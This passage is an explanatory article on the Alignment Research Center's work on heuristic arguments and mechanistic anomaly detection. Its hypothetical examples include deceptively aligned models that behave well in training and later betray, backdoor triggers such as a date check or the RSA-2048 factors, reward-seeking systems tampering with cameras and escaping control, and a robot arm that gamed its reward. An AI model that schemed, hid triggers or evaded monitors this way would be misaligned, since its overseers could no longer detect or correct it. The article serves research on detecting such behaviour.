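# ARC's heuristic arguments and mechanistic anomaly detection

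## Why ARC thinks checking outputs is not enough

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. ARC describes its current work as theoretical research on "formal mechanistic explanations" of neural networks, meaning explanations of a network's behaviour that are precise enough for a computer to use. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights until the program scores well on its training examples. Nobody can tell why a large network works by reading its weights, so developers judge it mostly by its outputs. This is an output check, whether a person or another AI system does the reviewing. ARC's research is based on the claim that output checks may fail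 for systems more capable than their overseers, and that overseers would then need to examine the computation that produced the output.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard illustration comes from its first major report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. An AI system operates the locks and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, in ways too intricate for the owners to follow. The owners watch through cameras and reward the system when the picture shows the diamond in its place. The system can produce that picture either by stopping a thief or by letting the thief leave with the diamond and putting a photograph of it in front of the lens.

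The report assumes that the system's internal state contains the missing information, since a system that can plan around a thief must represent what happens in the room. The owners could train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but they can grade its answers only when they can tell for themselves. In those cases, a system that reports what its internal state implies about the diamond earns the same grades as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. The answers differ only when the cameras mislead, and then the owners can't grade them reliably. The report describes a series of training strategies and a way in which each could still produce the wrong kind of answer.

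ARC worries about two failures. One is that training can reward behavior that only looks good. In his talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman (2023) gives a small, real example. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping it. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick, but Neyman worries that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to look for gaps in whatever oversight people build. This concern is an extrapolation to more capable systems, and the robot arm is not evidence for it.

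The other failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different aim it will pursue later. Its outputs during training may be good in every respect. In the vault, such a system would guard the diamond for as long as the owners could retrain it, and extra cameras would show nothing wrong. If two models return the same output on every training input, any score computed from those outputs is the same for both, so training cannot favour one over the other, even if they would act very differently elsewhere. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC* and the discussion beneath it, concludes that developers who train on behaviour alone are making an empirical bet about how the model will act in situations that training did not cover.

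### ARC's path from 2021 to 2026

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and their judgements become its training reward. Christiano had therefore helped to build the field's most widely used way of checking outputs before he started ARC in 2021. The report on latent knowledge appeared that December.

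ARC turned to mathematics in 2022, when Christiano, Neyman and Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The paper called for a general theory of heuristic arguments, which are proof-like chains of reasoning that give an estimate and can be overturned by further arguments. Late that year ARC also proposed using such arguments to flag an input on which a model produces its usual good result for an unusual reason. A separate team, ARC Evals, tested what leading AI models could do. It became an independent organisation in 2023 and took the name METR. METR began as an ARC project, according to its page *Paul Christiano*.

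Christiano moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jacob Hilton, who had also worked at OpenAI, led ARC in his absence. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. It no longer lists Neyman and Xu. Christiano has kept an advisory post at the institute's successor, and in September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business.

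ARC's near-term target has changed over these years. ARC previously described the purpose of explanations as identifying "when a novel input may lead to anomalous behavior". It now describes the target as outperforming random sampling, which means estimating a model's average behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Its research method has stayed the same. ARC rejects an algorithm if it can think of any plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail, which allows researchers to discard most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that it may therefore miss approaches that work because real networks have some helpful structure. So a researcher who expects better oversight to succeed and an ARC researcher who can describe how it would fail may disagree more about what standard a method should meet than about the facts.

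### Whether overseers need to look inside

Neyman describes a relatively common view that improving oversight will be enough to align even very advanced AI. He is fairly sympathetic to this view but thinks it is far from guaranteed. The argument for it is inductive. People can supervise a somewhat stronger AI system with help from systems they already trust, and if the stronger system turns out well, it can help them supervise the next one. Because each step is small, nobody has to judge a system far beyond them.

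The weak point is the evidence available to the overseer at each step. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on supervising systems smarter than oneself, attributes the difficulty to a lack of ground truth. Developers can correct a model and test it again if a person reading a transcript can see that something is wrong. This process stops working when the problem is too subtle for the reader to catch, and nothing in the transcript reveals the failure. The induction works only if every overseer can recognise its successor's failures, and in the vault example the overseer cannot.

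Neyman turns to the internals because of an intuition that a system carrying out a task and a system working out how to fool its overseers are probably performing different computations, even when the overseers see the same result. This is plausible, but it does not show that anyone can find the difference in a large network, or that finding it requires the kind of formal explanation ARC has in mind. Someone could accept that overseers need internal access and still prefer simpler tools.

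### Christiano's case for a backup plan

Christiano gives the fullest recent statement of ARC's position. He thinks current systems already take unintended actions to succeed at a task or to appear to succeed. Developers can build training environments that penalise such actions, but a model can lower its penalties either by behaving better or by getting better at avoiding penalties while still seeking reward. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely.

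He then asks what a penalty-avoiding model would do if it were much more capable. Escaping human control would become a way to cheat without being penalized. The developer would try to detect the escape, regain control and retrain the model, so the model would have an incentive to stop the developer from detecting the escape or regaining control. A very powerful and widely deployed system might be able to do this permanently.

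Christiano does not claim that more training of the present kind must produce reward-seekers, and he considers some of the alternatives worse. A model with an ambitious long-term goal, for example, might look better aligned than today's systems. Models already recognise when they are being evaluated, and one that wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever looked aligned in every test. If training pushed a model towards such a goal, its test results would improve, and further training might make it more capable without correcting the goal. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), written after his return to ARC, Christiano repeats the concern that training for reward could lead AI agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He estimates the overall risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and describes these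 figures as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model.

He argues that most current alignment research could fail against such models. Researchers who study generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike its training, try to adjust the training process so that good behaviour carries over. This does not help if capable models end up gaming their training whatever the settings. Monitoring and control are meant to make takeover attempts fail, but they stop working once people relying on untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection gives a warning, but the available responses are more effort on the same methods or a slowdown that may not hold. He expects the methods within each line of work to fail together, so having many of them gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

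He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He uses "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

On the same estimate, there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle be enough without anything ARC is trying to build. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. In those cases, an AI takeover could still happen because developers apply adequate methods badly, and a technical person might do more good by helping to apply them well. His argument therefore supports ARC's work as insurance, but it does not show that output checks are bound to fail.

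Doing the research early, as insurance, is worthwhile only if it would be hard to do once the problem appears. Christiano thinks that even a successful effort to gain time would probably yield months or years, and that a delay of four years is less likely than not. Immediate threats would take up people's attention during that period, and conceptual work by AI systems might still be optimised to impress in the short term. He also sees little reason to wait for more advanced models before starting. He expects a model that tries to take over a government to be more capable than one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to gain reward, but he doesn't expect its behaviour to be conceptually new. His case for starting now depends heavily on that judgement, because if highly capable systems differed in kind, researchers would have good reason to wait and study them.

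Some readers thought Christiano had conceded too much. One commenter on the post argued that no alignment technique now in use has a real chance of scaling. The commenter said that developers mostly apply more reinforcement learning and adjust rewards by hand, and that recent security incidents occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models even though the companies invested very different amounts in alignment. Supervision, the commenter added, was so poor that models hacked outside companies for weeks before anyone noticed. These impressions came without figures, and poor supervision today is also compatible with Christiano's view that developers could push existing methods much harder. Christiano replied that he counts adjusting training environments, training on documents about intended behaviour and running an AI monitor over live traffic as existing techniques. He gives them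 better odds than the commenter does, but he did not explain why. If the commenter is right, the case for ARC's type of work is stronger, because the backup would be needed in most futures instead of a quarter of them.

### Explanations that no human need read

Another commenter suggested that ARC's work is itself an attempt to shape generalisation. Christiano partly agreed, but said the usual approach optimises a model's score on the training inputs, then adjusts the architecture or the order of training in the hope that the model behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants to define a score that also covers behaviour in situations developers cannot create in the laboratory, estimate that score from the network's workings, and train on it. A badly behaved model can match a well-behaved one on the training inputs, but it would not get the same score if the estimate captures how it would act elsewhere.

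This purpose separates ARC's work from most mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts and algorithms that people can understand. Christiano regards the most ambitious work in that field as quite similar to ARC's. But a mechanistic explanation in ARC's sense is a formal object that a machine can use, and people don't need to understand it. It may be as large and complicated as the network.

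A reader asked what a successful explanation of a chess-playing network would look like if no human could read it. Christiano answered that it should let a machine predict how often the network wins from a given position with less computation than playing out many games. The output would never include a statement that the network is not trying to win. But the estimated chance of winning would fall in games where it was not trying, because an adequate explanation has to capture whatever mechanism links trying to winning. Overseers would apply the same approach to a takeover by estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. That estimate should jump when the model begins an attempt.

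If this worked, people would not need to understand the network, but they would still have to choose what question to ask. The problem from the vault example recurs here. If a model could take over in such a way that even an investigation would find nothing wrong, an accurate estimate of the investigation's findings would not raise an alarm. Christiano suggests asking about a more drastic inquiry, conducted after shutting down all AI systems and at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, while still being "far from bulletproof".

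### What to align to

One critic in the same discussion argued that even a complete explanation of every network would not be enough to tell whether an action is aligned, because that depends on who gave the instruction, what they meant, what they were mistaken about, who else the action affects and how events unfold. Judging whether an employee has served a manager's intent requires the same kinds of facts, and the critic doubted that "what the manager wanted" is well defined at all. The weights determine which computation takes place, but not which differences between computations matter to people. The critic accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrow properties, such as whether a system opened data without permission, but argued that this precision comes from leaving out the part of alignment people care about most.

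As a partial answer, Christiano hopes to define a thing in the world as the cause of certain patterns in what people observe. "The diamond is present" would then refer to whatever normally produces the picture of the diamond, so a photograph taped over the lens would not count. He calls this the philosophically tangled part of the project and says his account of why it should work is far from complete. Even a complete account would only let overseers ask whether the diamond is there. It would not settle whether they should want the system to guard diamonds.

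In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer, writing for himself and not for ARC, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients the plan requires. This would be a mathematically defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. Since no concise set of rules captures morality, Winer favours an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. Training it would mean rewarding actions that make the world better by that judgement, but not actions that merely influence the judgement. This is the vault problem again, with the user's opinion in place of the camera. He suspects ARC's tools could handle this if they work at all, but says ARC has not worked out how and will not be able to test such techniques for years. He considers this the most neglected part of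 ARC's agenda.

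## How heuristic arguments estimate behaviour from a network's weights

ARC wants a program that can calculate, from a network's weights, how often the network would do something its overseers object to. An exact calculation is infeasible for almost any network of interest, and a proof would have to rule out every possible coincidence among the network's parts. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with many open questions and often reach a good estimate anyway. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to turn this informal skill into rules a computer could follow.

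### The presumption of independence

The average of the product of two uncertain quantities X and Y, written E[XY], depends on how X and Y are related. Under the presumption of independence, someone who knows of no relation estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], the product of the two averages, and revises the estimate if they find one. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the idea in much this form in 2012. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a later work on the same problem, cites many heuristic arguments in mathematics but little earlier work on the rules that govern them.

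Prime numbers give a well-known example. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/ln² N, which predicts infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved this. Known corrections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%, mainly because x + 2 must be odd whenever x is an odd prime. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, but that prediction disappears once the estimate accounts for one of the two numbers always being even.

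A smaller case shows how a correction works. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and consider the formula "X and (X or Y)". Its first part is true with probability 1/2 and its second with probability 3/4, so presuming the parts are independent gives an estimate of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. But X appears in both parts. "X or Y" equals X + Y − XY, and the covariances of X with these three terms are 1/4, 0 and 1/8, so the covariance between the two parts is 1/4 + 0 − 1/8 = 1/8. Adding this covariance raises the estimate to 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, which is correct because the formula is true exactly when X is.

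The error can be larger when a computation reuses its inputs several times. Christiano and colleagues work through a small logic circuit with three input bits. Two of its gates share an input, so treating every gate as independent overestimates the probability that the circuit outputs 1, giving 30/64 instead of the true 16/64.

### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and always returns a best guess at the quantity's value, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement unless it receives a valid proof. Any single heuristic argument can be overturned, so the estimator has to combine several, including ones that support different estimates.

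Christiano and colleagues want an estimator with six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If someone can prove that a quantity is never negative, there should be an argument that keeps its estimate from going negative. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of their estimates. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

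ARC deliberately does not require each new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should move the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to mislead can usually exploit this by choosing which arguments to present.

ARC's main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones. ARC tests a candidate on examples, each consisting of a quantity, an estimate and an informal argument that mathematicians find convincing. It should be possible to formalize the argument so that the estimator returns roughly that estimate, and the estimator should keep returning it even when an adversary adds misleading arguments. This is hard even in a narrow field. For example, one could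 model the primes as a random set and let each argument add a proven property of the primes that the set must share. Someone who can choose those properties freely can lead the model to any conclusion.

An estimator can be confidently wrong even when it is given arguments that weren't chosen to mislead it. A simple heuristic argument gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, yet there are none. The argument treats possible solutions as independent, but a formula turns any solution into infinitely many others, and closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The stated probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will find a relation the argument overlooked. An overseer who received a very low estimate of the probability of catastrophe from such a method would face the same uncertainty.

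### Carrying an estimate through a network

Cumulants extend the presumption of independence to more than two quantities. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures any relation among three quantities that their means and covariances don't account for, and higher orders continue the pattern. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), every cumulant above the second order is zero.

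Higher orders matter because covariances can miss a relation completely. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 exactly when they differ. The three bits can never all equal 1, but every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero and the presumption gives this event a probability of 1/8. Adding the third-order cumulant, −1/8, gives the correct answer of zero.

Cumulant propagation carries these numbers forward through a network. The simplest case is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

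1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, each variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Pass them through the matrix, which takes only algebra. If a neuron (one entry in a layer's list) computes aU + bV, its mean is a times the mean of U plus b times the mean of V. Its variance is a²Var(U) + b²Var(V) + 2ab Cov(U, V). Similar rules hold for higher orders.
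3. Pass them through the fixed function, where approximation comes in. The algorithm replaces the function with a polynomial that fits it well for a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance, and works out the new cumulants from that. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, for example, has a mean of about 0.4σ after ReLU.
4. Discard cumulants above a chosen order, repeat for every layer, and return the mean of the final output.

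The crudest version tracks only means. Another also tracks covariances, and other researchers had already applied it to neural networks. None of these versions runs an input through the network.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a general estimator of this kind in 2022, which uses arguments to choose which correlations to track. They considered it inadequate because it often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. For example, suppose three mutually exclusive events each have probability 1/3. Each pair has covariance −1/9, so using only means and covariances, the estimated probability that all three occur is 1/27 − 3/27 = −2/27. The true probability is 0, and the estimate is wrong because it omits the third-order cumulant.

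### The turn to competing with sampling

For several years ARC had no benchmark for when an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, which Neyman and his colleagues describe in *Competing with sampling*. They imagine a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. One process searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes likely, and another trains the model to make them rare. Both need the probability of a catastrophe, which random sampling can't measure if catastrophes almost never appear in the sample.

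Neyman gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one by chance would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 × 10⁶. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

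The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always be at least this competitive with sampling. For any network M, it holds that there is an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights. An estimator that receives the weights, the explanation and an error tolerance ε should then meet three conditions:

- It runs in time of order Time(M)/ε², which is about the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
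- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, the same error one would expect from averaging those runs.
- It is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy this version of the requirement just by containing the answer. ARC's final version therefore gives the network an extra random input, called a context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average across contexts that could not have been known when the explanation was produced.

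ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means that the estimate follows from the network's structure and never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with n input bits, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because only those 100 outputs have been established, and a higher estimate would require an explanation of the pattern. ARC's researchers say they agree on the word's meaning well enough to guide their work. But an outsider can't prove or refute the general principle while one of its conditions remains undefined.

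The case for the principle rests on the belief that surprising regularities have explanations. ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle. If a circuit outputs 1 in 49% of cases when a simple argument predicts 50%, and the gap is too large for chance, some structure must be responsible. An explanation could identify that structure, and the estimator could use its remaining time to check whatever is effectively random.

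Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes, because an estimator that always returned zero would already meet the error condition for any event with probability below about ε². ARC further conjectures that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have so much structure to exploit.

### Rare outputs in small language models

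ARC had already tried a version of the rare-event problem on real language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Wu and Hilton asked how often a particular token would get the highest score on random text.

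Wu and Hilton drew the text from eight sources, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, and chose each token independently. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source to measure the true frequencies of output tokens. They then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling would rarely produce the target token in that many runs.

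ARC's method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal state just before the final scoring step. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, presumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns n real states into n² synthetic ones, so 65,536 runs could in principle be enough to estimate the probability of events rarer than one in a billion. The main alternative was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token is more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change.

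Both forms of importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tried beat ARC's method, which did beat ordinary sampling. One form did better on the smaller models, and the other, which can exploit interactions between tokens, did better on the larger ones. The result counts against this use of the presumption of independence. It is weaker evidence against deducing behaviour from weights, because the method used that presumption only once, at the end of the network, and applied it to states collected by sampling.

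Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like theirs because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. One example they give is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs. Their experiments included no such case and covered only single-token outputs, whereas the dangerous behaviour ARC worries about would probably unfold over long texts or sequences of actions.

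*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task. It introduces a new way of scoring estimates in the same range of probabilities, and a method called GA-AMLS that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten given the previous step, the whole chain has a probability of one in a billion. ARC itself moved to studying simpler networks, where it could analyse the errors mathematically.

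### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulant propagation to untrained networks with random Gaussian weights. The algorithm takes one network's weights and estimates that network's average output over random Gaussian inputs.

The outline of the algorithm dates from 2022, but it needed changes to compete with sampling. In a wide layer, two different neurons are only weakly correlated, so discarding higher-order terms does little harm. This doesn't hold for a neuron paired with itself, because its variance stays large however wide the layer is. The researchers therefore took extra care with terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed these changes as a test, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider. ARC says it found these details because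 of the new benchmark, which is some evidence that comparing the algorithm with sampling was useful.

For networks of fixed depth, the researchers proved that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial functions between layers. For ReLU, they tested networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. At width 256, with the same amount of arithmetic, their best algorithms had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms were less accurate than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Even when the algorithms need less arithmetic than sampling, they often take longer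 to run because ARC has not optimised the code for hardware.

The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU layer of a network with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the average output became a small probability. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. Sampling at that budget is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller. This is the best evidence so far that deduction from weights can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample.

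These results all concern untrained networks. Random weights keep the distribution inside a wide network close to Gaussian, so a few low-order cumulants describe it well. Training can make particular high-order relations important, and an algorithm that discards them may then miss the behaviour an overseer cares about. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton's team compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Each time training changes the weights, the inductive step would update which relations the estimator tracks, and the team expects this to be much harder. The team also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

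The problem also remains unsolved for random networks that are narrow or very deep, though ARC considers random networks the natural place to start. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have opened part of the problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets a width of 256 and eight hidden layers for the opening round, a depth at which ARC's own methods had begun to struggle. Contestants try to estimate the average output as accurately as they can within a limit on computation. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it. Later rounds offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

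### Triggers that nobody can produce

David Matolcsi, who contributed theory to Wu and Hilton's project, raises a problem that would remain even if estimates became very accurate. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well on every input except one that contains those primes. Developers couldn't write the trigger into a test, and a random number of the right length would match one of the primes with a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Matolcsi objects that such a probability is too small to train against, because even a correct estimate would affect the training score so little that a tiny gain in ordinary performance would outweigh removing the dangerous behaviour.

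The objection applies to a proposal by Wu and Hilton for detecting deceptive alignment. They suggest choosing an input distribution broad enough to include anything the model might receive in deployment, then estimating how often the model would act catastrophically. The breadth of that distribution makes this trigger very improbable. Giving extra weight to tiny probabilities would help only if the estimator could distinguish this trigger from every other unlikely route to catastrophe.

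*Competing with sampling* briefly gives ARC's answer, which is to make the input distribution adjustable and include distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, a developer can define an input as "the prime factors of RSA-2048" without knowing those factors. The trigger is certain to fire on that input, and an estimator could in principle derive this from the definition. The search for dangerous inputs would then have to find the right definition among all possible ones, presumably by detecting from the weights that the model checks for those factors. ARC treats this as one of the plan's less difficult technical problems, but its experiments so far have used input distributions that are easy to sample from.

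## How mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and what stands against it

An accurate estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe describes its average behaviour, but overseers also have to decide whether to trust a particular result, such as a plan after which the cameras will still show the diamond. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), which Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Xu, proposes a test for such cases. The test flags an input if the model's usual result comes about for a different reason than in training, and nobody has to describe the bad reason in advance.

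### From known good cases to an alarm

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements, as when a factory rejects a part whose size is far from the average. This would not help in the vault, because a successful thief leaves the cameras showing an ordinary picture. ARC's procedure looks for unusual computation instead:

1. Collect cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and the diamond really does stay in the vault. Prepare them so carefully that tampering and other bad reasons account for at most a tiny share, ε, of the effect.
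2. Find a mechanistic explanation of why the model predicts this picture so often. It will usually combine many mechanisms.
3. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the collected cases. The full set of good mechanisms must be one of these parts, though nobody knows which.
4. When a new input produces the same picture, check whether all of these partial explanations cover it. If even one does not, raise an alarm.

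Suppose four mechanisms account for 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the collected cases, and ε is 0.5%. Every sufficient partial explanation must include the first three but can omit the fourth, so the detector flags any input that relies on the fourth. If ε were 10%, a partial explanation could also omit the 9.9% mechanism, and the detector would flag harmless inputs. The method therefore needs very clean data. It also needs explanations that divide into parts the way a sum divides into terms. If a partial explanation could accept or reject individual cases arbitrarily, overseers would learn nothing from the test.

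In the vault, the model might predict a steady picture because the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the cameras pick up light reflected from it. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation based on stable atoms does not cover it. ARC argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would fail the test, because the usual explanation relies on atoms staying in place under small disturbances and a theft is a very large disturbance.

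Neyman describes the check in terms of activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The explanation identifies the features of those activations, such as the product of three of them, that cause the model to do well on the known good cases. Overseers use only these features to predict the model's reward on the new input. If the model gets a high reward that the features do not predict, it must have done so in some other way.

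### A model that waits for its chance

ARC hopes the same procedure would catch deceptive alignment. Its example is a model that wants to maximise paperclips but is trained to predict videos. In training, it predicts honestly because this helps it survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be active in both situations, but the predictions vary with the model's beliefs in training and with its strategy in deployment. An explanation of the honest predictions might therefore not cover the strategic ones.

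In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu discussed a simpler case. A model checks the date every day and will kill everyone on day 50, but its training ends on day 40. Any explanation of why it was harmless in training must include the claim that the check always came back negative. That claim is false on day 50, so a detector could raise an alarm without knowing what the model is about to do. Overseers could then take the model offline and retrain it on that case. This would not be enough if a shutdown were itself catastrophic, or if the overseers could not judge the case even after the alarm.

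Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that betrayal would count as a new reason. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and at that level of description it later betrays for the same reason. It may also have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed, in which case the supposedly good cases already contain the mechanism behind the betrayal.

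Xu's day-50 example suggests replying with a narrower description of the reason, down to the individual check whose answer changed. But Xu conceded that this rule would also flag a model trained before 2024 the first time it saw a date in 2024. Matolcsi allows that some definition may catch the schemer without constant false alarms, but says he never understood why ARC expects one to exist. The dispute is hard to settle while ARC has no definition of a mechanism to test.

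### Honest defences that look strange

In Matolcsi's main example of a false alarm, a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place. Nothing like this happened in the collected cases. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would treat this defence as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still treat camera tampering as unusual.

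ARC had raised the same difficulty in 2022. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever defence and a tampered camera are both new, and the detector may flag both as anomalous. An overseer who blocked everything the detector flagged would lose the AI's help in emergencies that require a new response.

Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. Matolcsi expects an alarm whenever a thief brings a slightly different drill, while his colleagues at ARC thought only something stranger would trigger one. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has a working algorithm. An ARC researcher who replied to him counted false alarms among the most serious objections, but said Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them.

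Xu gave Filan two reasons for hope. First, if the world keeps producing cases of the same general kind, then after a detector has been trained on a million good cases, a new mechanism should appear only about once in a million cases, which is rare enough for people to inspect each alarm. Second, a model can handle new inputs with a mechanism it already uses. For example, a model that has learned to add can apply the same procedure to numbers larger than any in its training data, and this should not raise an alarm.

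Filan was sceptical of the second reason, arguing that someone who learns chess after playing other board games reasons the same way only at a very high level of description. At that level, a model that is always waiting until it can take over also does the same thing every day. Xu called the objection "extremely valid" and answered it by narrowing what the detector has to explain.

### Normal on camera, safe for any reason

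Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in the vault for any reason. The detector would then examine only how the diamond's presence leads to the readings, not how the AI protected the diamond.

His sketch uses two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present in half the training cases and both sensors nearly always respond to it. Each sensor is on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on together a quarter of the time, but they are on together about half the time. The diamond is the common cause that explains the difference. A disturbance can also switch on either sensor by itself, but the two disturbances almost never happen together. An explanation that assumes they never do can therefore still account for, say, 99.9% of the variation in training.

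For a new input on which both sensors are on, the detector looks for a partial explanation that is sufficient on the training cases and accounts for each reading separately, but does not imply that both are on together. If it finds one, it raises an alarm.

Xu then imagines an AI system that controls five levers, each costing $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the thief. The fourth switches on one sensor and the fifth switches on the other, so tampering costs $2 and honest protection costs $3. If the AI builds the wall, the detector can explain each reading only by including the wall's role in keeping the diamond in place. It can't drop the link from the diamond to both sensors, because the training cases require it, so the explanation implies that both sensors are on. The detector therefore raises no alarm, even though the training cases included no walls. If the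 AI pulls levers four and five instead, each reading has its own cause. The detector can still treat these causes as never coinciding, so it raises an alarm.

Filan objected that if an AI reliably gets what it wants, then "the AI wanted both sensors on" is a single cause that explains both readings, much as the diamond does. Xu answered that an explanation must describe in detail how the action works, and that tampering has to affect each sensor separately, but he admitted that he found this part confusing. ARC described a very similar test in 2022 and considered it plausible for simple explanations such as those of cumulant propagation, but set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work. Xu said the most likely outcome of the whole approach was that "we just get nothing".

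### Tampering that falls apart when half done

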